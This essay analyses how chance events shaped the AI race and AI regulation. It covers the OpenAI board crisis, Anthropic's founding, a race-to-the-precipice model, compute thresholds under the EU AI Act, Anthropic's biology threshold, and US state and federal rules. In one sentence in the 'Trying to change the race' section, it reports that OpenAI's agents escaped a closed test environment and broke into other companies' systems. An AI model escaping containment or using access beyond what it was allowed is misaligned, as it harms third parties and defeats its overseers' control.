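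The changes to the board lasted much longer. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chairman and still is. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation by a law firm. The firm concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

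The crisis also showed that the nonprofit's strongest power was hard to use. OpenAI has since turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit now owns 22.5% of that company, and Microsoft owns 23.3%. OpenAI might have made this change anyway to raise money, so the crisis may have affected only its timing or terms.

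Sutskever left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build only a safe superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems with Sutskever, went to Anthropic. Murati left that September and later founded Thinking Machines Lab. The dismissal may not have caused all of these departures, since OpenAI's staff already disagreed about safety before it. But nothing comparable to the staff letter brought these people back, and their new companies still exist.

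### The founding of Anthropic

An earlier departure from OpenAI changed the ranking of laboratories much more, although it drew much less attention. Amodei and a small group of colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he left because he feared that OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, laboratories focused on safety should be among the leaders.

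Employees and investors wanted Altman back after his dismissal, whereas Anthropic, once founded, could raise money, hire and grow by itself. Its researchers would presumably have done valuable work at OpenAI too, so the effect of Anthropic's founding on the general level of AI is much less certain than its effect on which laboratory leads. Even when Anthropic took the lead in June 2026, its models raised the capability frontier only slightly.

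Anthropic's effect on norms is in dispute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes responsible practices attractive and others copy them. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is one interested party's account, and he also concedes that leading gives a company more influence on others but accelerates the field.

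### A race in which safety costs speed

Adding a competitor raises the risk of disaster in the best-known model of a race to build powerful AI, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

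A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

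1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth se, the difference between its own success and the rival's.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster. This costs ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the result is above 1, they choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2, so that the full range of skill counts twice as much as the full range of safety, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

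| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. So does knowledge of the teams' capabilities, which surprised the researchers. When every team's capability is public, the best team sets its safety level at its lead over the second-best team divided by the level of enmity, so a narrow lead means little caution. A team that knew nothing about capabilities, including its own, would have no reason to reduce safety in response to a close rival.

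However, additional teams make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a team capable enough to win while being cautious. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In this model, an event has a lasting effect on safety only if it changes the number of teams, their enmity, their information or the importance of skill. Otherwise, the teams return to the same equilibrium. Replacing a chief executive for five days changes none of these four quantities. Founding Anthropic added a team, and going from four teams to five raises the risk from 61% to 67% if μ is 2, enmity is 1 and all capabilities are public. Amodei's argument depends on effects outside the model, such as teams learning safety methods from one another.

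The real race also differs from the model because laboratories release new AI systems every few months. One victory does not end the competition, and a company that causes a small accident can lose customers or face new rules before it causes a large one. The model better fits a final stage in which one system gives its owner a decisive advantage. For now, it is most useful as a list of what would have to change.

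### Can an early lead decide the winner?

The race model leaves open whether the current leader will stay ahead. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur described how chance can determine this when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, a property called increasing returns.

In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B. While the two are about level, each buyer chooses the one they prefer. If chance puts A far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the tastes of even those who prefer B, and everyone buys A from then on. The same happens with B if it gets far enough ahead. The lead changes at random until it crosses one of these two thresholds, so early accidents decide the winner, which may be the worse technology.

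An urn with one red and one blue ball illustrates the mechanism, in which early luck matters most and its effect persists. Each ball drawn at random goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, red has two-thirds of the balls, and its expected share stays at two-thirds however many draws follow. If the urn held 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one would raise red's expected share only to 50.5%.

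The effect of a lucky draw depends on the rule for adding balls to the urn. If you add a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn, the shares drift back to half and half. If you instead draw three times, replacing the ball each time, and add one of whichever colour came up more often, a colour with two-thirds of the balls gets 74% of the new ones. Its lead then tends to grow until it has nearly all the balls. Increasing returns lock in a winner only if they are strong enough to give the leader a larger share of new gains than it already has of the total.

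AI companies plausibly have increasing returns, since customers bring revenue, revenue buys computing power, and better models speed up research. Yet OpenAI did not keep its early lead. The benchmark record later passed to Google, back to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, which roughly tied with OpenAI in November 2026.

Spending follows a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third each year and double in about two and a half years. Strong increasing returns should have made OpenAI, the early leader, grow faster than Anthropic.

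Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Menlo has an interest in that result, but its estimate agrees with the direction of the spending figures. Business customers can switch fairly easily, and more than a hundred OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic during OpenAI's board crisis. ChatGPT remained the most popular chatbot among consumers through 2025, so the effects of early luck may last longer where habit matters more.

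Laboratories copy each other's work, which helps explain why technical leads, such as the one in reasoning models, are short. People also carry knowledge when they move between laboratories, as Anthropic's founders and Leike did, but nobody has measured how much this shortens leads.

Increasing returns may nevertheless protect the leading group as a whole. Matching Anthropic's current computing budget would take close to $40 billion a year, about ninety times what Anthropic spent in 2023. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines Lab has joined the three companies at the top. The order within the group can keep changing while the cost of entering it rises. Anthropic's faster growth could also be the start of a new lock-in in its favor, and three years of growth figures are not enough to rule that out.

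### Trying to change the race

Small events mostly changed the ranking of the laboratories and left the competitive pressure between them in place. In 2026 some laboratories tried to reduce that pressure.

On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company, and the blogger thezvi reproduces the text of its endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

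The signatories acknowledged that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both get more if both slow down than if both race.

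The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. If racing alone towards a dangerous technology is worth only 2, a laboratory does best to slow down when the other does and to race when the other races. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the laboratories trust each other. A small event, such as one credible promise, could therefore move them from racing to restraint. In a true prisoner's dilemma the same promise would change nothing, and the laboratories would need a binding agreement or a law.

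For a day in September, the laboratories' leaders behaved as though mistrust was what had kept them from slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on Saturday the 12th, argued that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival laboratory, agreed about an hour later, followed by Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m.

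This kind of agreement is easy to give. David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show they were seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

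On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It included independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

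### The proposed wait

At the end of November Amodei proposed a more specific rule, which would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop the next one. The wait is meant to weaken the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Because the rule would apply to each new model, it would disturb the system repeatedly, unlike a single pause.

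Even so, the delay may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the latest model from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. The estimate depends on the forecasting model's uncertain assumptions about how much AI contributes to research, but this explanation is plausible regardless of them.

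Sacks again objected that the plan was regulatory capture. He argued that large laboratories can spread the fixed costs of compliance over a single family of models, while small companies with many customised models cannot. This is a serious objection to mandatory audits and risk assessments if they apply to small models too. It is a weaker objection to the wait, which applies to frontier models and so mainly affects the companies that build them. A wait could even narrow a leader's advantage, because the leader has the most to gain from using its newest model immediately.

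Anthropic has also partly met the challenge Sacks set in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company also adopted a 14-day version of the wait. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

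Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors were not worried about the delay, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

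### Whether rivals cancel or copy restraint

In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals keep racing when one laboratory slows down. The race model gives a more hopeful result if one team can commit first. Without such a commitment, two teams with full enmity both choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium when μ is 1 and neither knows its own or the other's capability. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

If one team commits to complete safety before the other chooses, the other does best by raising its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, because against a slower rival it can win often enough while taking less risk. The risk of disaster then falls to 12%. If the other team stayed at 0.5, it would win seven races out of eight, and the risk would fall only to 44%. The committed team also gains from the other's best reply. It wins a third of the races, all safely, whereas in the old equilibrium it won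 half of them but half of those wins ended in disaster, so it won safely in only a quarter of races.

In this calculation one team moves first, unlike in the equilibria of Armstrong and colleagues. The result holds only if the rival sees the first team's commitment and believes it. With more than two teams, the others still compete with one another, so one team's restraint has less effect.

Laboratories have copied each other's procedures more than each other's delays. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. According to Amodei, the White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Common causes, such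 as pressure from governments, may explain part of this, but a procedure is easy to copy because adopting it does little to weaken a laboratory's position in the race.

Rivals have not copied delays in the same way, and none stopped work when OpenAI paused. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for laboratories to prove their safeguards before each further step. Hassabis backed a call for a global pact. In the account by VandeHei and Allen, none of them committed to a delay of their own. They had only hours to respond, so this is weak evidence of what they will do when Anthropic's next model is late.

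A joint slowdown by US companies would face the same problem between countries. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would be shorter than that lead, but the year or two that Amodei hoped for would exceed it unless China slowed down too.

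## Laws and safety thresholds

A law could slow all the AI laboratories in a country at once, which no laboratory can do by pausing alone. The law has to specify which AI systems it covers, and legislators often do this by setting a threshold on a quantity that varies gradually, such as the computing power used in training. Companies set similar thresholds in their own safety policies.

### Small differences near a limit

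Suppose a regulator bans any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous skills. The test has a standard error of 3 points, so repeated tests of one model would scatter around its true score with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the regulator judges a model over the limit is

P = Φ((true score − 50) / 3)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

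| True score | Chance of a verdict over the limit |
|---|---|
| 44 | 2% |
| 47 | 16% |
| 49 | 37% |
| 51 | 63% |
| 53 | 84% |
| 56 | 98% |

Going from 49.5 to 50.5 raises the chance by 13 percentage points, while going from 40 to 41 raises it by about 0.1 percentage points.

A more accurate test reduces the effect of chance on the verdict but increases the effect of small real differences near the limit. If the limit is 50 and the standard error is 1, a model with a true score of 49 has a 16% chance of being judged over the limit, and a model at 51 has an 84% chance. Retesting can also bias the result if the developer may choose which score to submit. With a standard error of 3, a model with a true score of 53 has an 84% chance of exceeding the limit on a single test, but a 60% chance if the developer tests it three times and submits the lowest score.

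AI models keep improving, which changes the effect of random errors in testing. If a developer's true scores rise by a point a month, its models take a year to go from 44 to 56. Testing errors then affect when the regulator first acts, but it will almost certainly act eventually. If the scores level off at 49, testing errors determine whether the regulator acts at all.

### The EU's limit of 10^25 operations

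The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

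Training runs of this size are no longer remarkable. An H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would finish such a run in about a month. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, would take less than five hours if a single run could use the whole site at the same efficiency.

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably exceeded the limit and 22 more that it could not rule out, but its list stops at mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. Steady exponential growth from 33 to that range would put the number at about 55 to 85 now.

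Nobody outside the laboratories has an exact count, because many developers don't publish how much computing power they used. Epoch AI often has to estimate it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. In a test on a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights, trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25, which was above the limit although the true figure was below it. An error of that size would not change the classification of a model trained with 10^26 operations.

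A fixed compute limit covers more models each year because training budgets grow. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI, 2025) projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from about 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 by 2030. It also projects that a limit that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

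Better algorithms let more capable models stay below the limit. GPT-4, the strongest public model while EU legislators were negotiating the rule in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the computing power needed for a given capability has since fallen threefold a year, a developer could now match GPT-4 with about 4 × 10^23 operations, a twenty-fifth of the limit.

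DeepSeek-R1 showed this as early as January 2025. Its base model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit, and the later reinforcement learning added comparatively little. Yet R1 came within 3 points of OpenAI's o1 on the ECI. So the rule now covers many models well behind the frontier and can miss some that are stronger than the models it was meant to cover.

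The limit on training compute is even less informative because models can also use more computing power when they answer. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or answer it many times and pick the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^24 operations that matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much computing power per answer. Existing models can't always make good use of so much extra computing power, since researchers need substantial time to get past each plateau. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's rule imposes no duty based on computing power at the time of use. One possible remedy is a second, lower limit for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

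The Act lets the Commission put a model below the limit in the stricter class if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model that the Commission could classify this way, even though it was trained with only 10^24 operations.

The Commission can also change the limit without new legislation, so a few officials could move it, but so far they have left it where it was in 2023. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher limit to ease the burden on local firms. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the limit and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

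Enforcement also depends on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check reported computing power or to find undisclosed training runs. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter asking EU leaders to build that capacity. Until they do, a developer whose training run comes to 1.1 × 10^25 operations has an incentive to recalculate and report a figure below the 10^25 threshold.

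### Anthropic's biology threshold

A limit on what a model can do avoids the problems of counting operations, but someone has to measure that ability. Anthropic's safety policy has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and the higher CB-2 for help with novel ones. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of one of Anthropic's assessments, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-resourced team would need.

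By Anthropic's own account, its models have been near the CB-2 threshold since the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, the company reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty (*System Card*, 2026). In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

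*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence for the November verdict. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

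One measure had nearly doubled while another remained low, so the verdict depended on how Anthropic weighed them. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 is like the model at 44 in the earlier example or the one at 49.

The threshold for novel weapons has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new version among that summer's changes to company policy. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations from the spring, reports that since February the policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. As a result, luck in any single test matters less, and the judgement of the people who write the assessment matters more.

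Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a step change in advance. Some skills appear abruptly, as in the addition experiments with small models, and a slowly rising score doesn't predict that. If three successive models score 30, 32 and 34 against a limit of 50, the trend puts the limit eight models away, but the next model could score 60. Testing that model before its release would still reveal the jump if the test measured the right skill. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on labor-intensive tests, which are hard to repeat for every version.

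Deciding whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold may change less in practice than a yes-or-no threshold suggests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic took these precautions without deciding that the model had crossed CB-2.

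Even a good test of a model does not establish how much the model would help someone in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

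The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. With so few successes, it would usually have failed to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested novices, whereas CB-2 concerns expert teams. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. A company that waited for trials like this before tightening its safeguards would always be acting on evidence about older models.

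### Why laws change in bursts

A bill is subject to a threshold, since it has no legal force until enough people have voted for it or signed it. Small events can affect whether some rule passes, when it passes and how it is worded.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, describes a pattern called punctuated equilibrium, in which institutions resist pressure for long periods and then change in bursts. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most policy to specialised committees and the interest groups around them, who tend to keep it as it is. When an event draws wide attention to a subject, people outside that circle become involved and policy can change quickly. One of the book's cases is American nuclear power, which had official support for decades before public attention turned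 to its dangers. Later studies of government budgets found the same pattern, with many tiny changes, a few huge ones and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would predict.

Suppose, as a simple model, that pressure for a law rises by one point a month and legislators act when it reaches 24. A scandal that permanently adds 3 points brings the law forward by three months. If the effect of the scandal fades within weeks, it changes the date only if the pressure has already reached 21. In both cases, the law would have passed eventually without the scandal. But if pressure has stopped rising at 22, the law passes only if there is a scandal.

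The theory explains the pattern of many decisions better than it forecasts a single one. Nobody can measure how close the pressure is to the threshold, and after a law passes, it is easy to describe the preceding months as a build-up.

### California's veto and what came back

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on the safety of the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to be able to turn off models under their control and to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among the opponents.

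Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

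| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Adopt one and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
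| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days in most cases |
| Penalties | Up to a share of the training cost | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the central duty of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Mowshowitz had summed up most of SB 1047's safeguards as having a safety policy, publishing it and following it, and SB 53 requires the same. SB 53 also kept a computing-power threshold, even though Newsom had objected to regulating models by size. His veto removed the shutdown duty, the audits and the threat of large penalties, and delayed the law by about a year.

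One person therefore decided the date and much of the wording. It is less certain that some rule would have passed regardless of who was governor. The legislature passed both bills, which suggests lasting pressure, but Newsom signed the second. A governor who opposed all regulation could have vetoed both, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, she might have had a stricter text to match. His veto's effect on the wording of state law therefore grew even after he signed SB 53.

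Congress could have undone much of this in 2025, when the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a five-year compromise on 29 June, then withdrew her support, and the remaining backing collapsed. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A final vote can therefore be a poor measure of how close a decision was, or of whether one legislator could have changed it, because legislators abandon a side that is about to lose.

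### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, show that a rule's start date can change while the rule stays in place. The AI Act originally applied these rules to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2027. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

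Much of the delay came from technical committees. The easiest way for companies to show that they comply is to follow official standards, which the Commission requested from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. No single person caused this, and replacing one official would probably not have saved 16 months.

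The amendment nearly missed a deadline. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first duties would have applied. If a dispute had delayed it by two more weeks, companies would briefly have been subject to duties that legislators had already agreed to postpone. Regulators would have been unlikely to rush to fine anyone, so the lasting effect would probably have been small.

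Negotiators had more influence on the wording. Under the original Act, a company must register a system used in a high-risk field even if it decides that the system itself is not high-risk. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, but Freshfields reports that negotiators kept a lighter version of it. The amendment also added prohibitions, including one on apps that create fake nude images of real people. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause in European AI regulation.

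The European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments all take part in changing EU laws, so one government's change of mind rarely reverses a law. This also makes mistakes slow to correct.

### An order that one signature could remove

An American executive order needs only the president's signature, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

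The order was revoked before its limit had much effect. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations, came out a month later, in February 2025, although its training must have begun before the revocation. If the order had lasted two more years, it would have covered perhaps 30 models.

Trump had campaigned on revoking the order, so whether it survived depended more on the election than on anything he decided in January. He won the three closest states he needed, Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, by a combined 230,000 votes or so, of some 155 million cast nationwide. A small shift in opinion could have kept the order in force, while the same shift in California would not have changed which party controlled the state.

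Some of the aims of Biden's order returned under the president who revoked it. The White House accord of September 2026 includes independent audits, which go further in one respect than the reports the order required, but the accord is voluntary and a company can leave it. Rules that depend on the executive alone are easy to tighten as well as to drop. For example, officials repeatedly revised the export controls on chips.

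### The proposed ban and the talks with China

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. As that title suggests, the list of traits matters as much as the word "superintelligence", because it determines whether the ban would cover models already on sale. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again urged a full ban in a Senate speech in early December.

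The political pressure has grown. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A ban, like most bills, would still need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Unless Trump supports it or many Republicans change sides, the full ban is so far from passing that a single speech or a few changed votes would make little difference. A narrower bill, such as the waiting period that Amodei proposed, could come close enough to passing that a few senators or one serious accident could decide it.

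Talks between governments can change faster because fewer people have to agree. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed they needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

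An earlier meeting in September had produced more definite results. The US announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Even if the leaders agree on little else, officials can use such a channel to ask about an accident before either side assumes it was an attack. The two presidents could start these arrangements without asking a legislature, and either could end them the same way.

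## Whether AI could have been invented differently

Laws, pauses and rivalries can change when an AI system appears and who controls it. Technological determinists think these matter little in the long run, because physics and economic incentives largely fix what people will invent. If they are right, technological development damps almost every disturbance, including the decisions of governments and laboratories.

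### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way. They have an interest in this conclusion, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

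Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through it. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues explain such coincidences by the way inventions depend on earlier ones. A telescope, for example, requires ground lenses, so many people can build one once lens grinding is known.

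Barnett and colleagues also cite civilisations that developed apart as evidence that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

They argue that resistance fails, citing Britain's early ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American limits on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They accept that a society can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power. But they expect restraint to fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else provides, and they think AI that fully replaces human workers is such a technology.

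### How often people make the same discovery

Famous coincidences prove that independent discovery happens, but not that it is common. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to count it:

| Field | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, 1966 | Scientists who said someone had already beaten them to their current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
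| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Proteins whose structure more than one team was working out independently | 2.9% |
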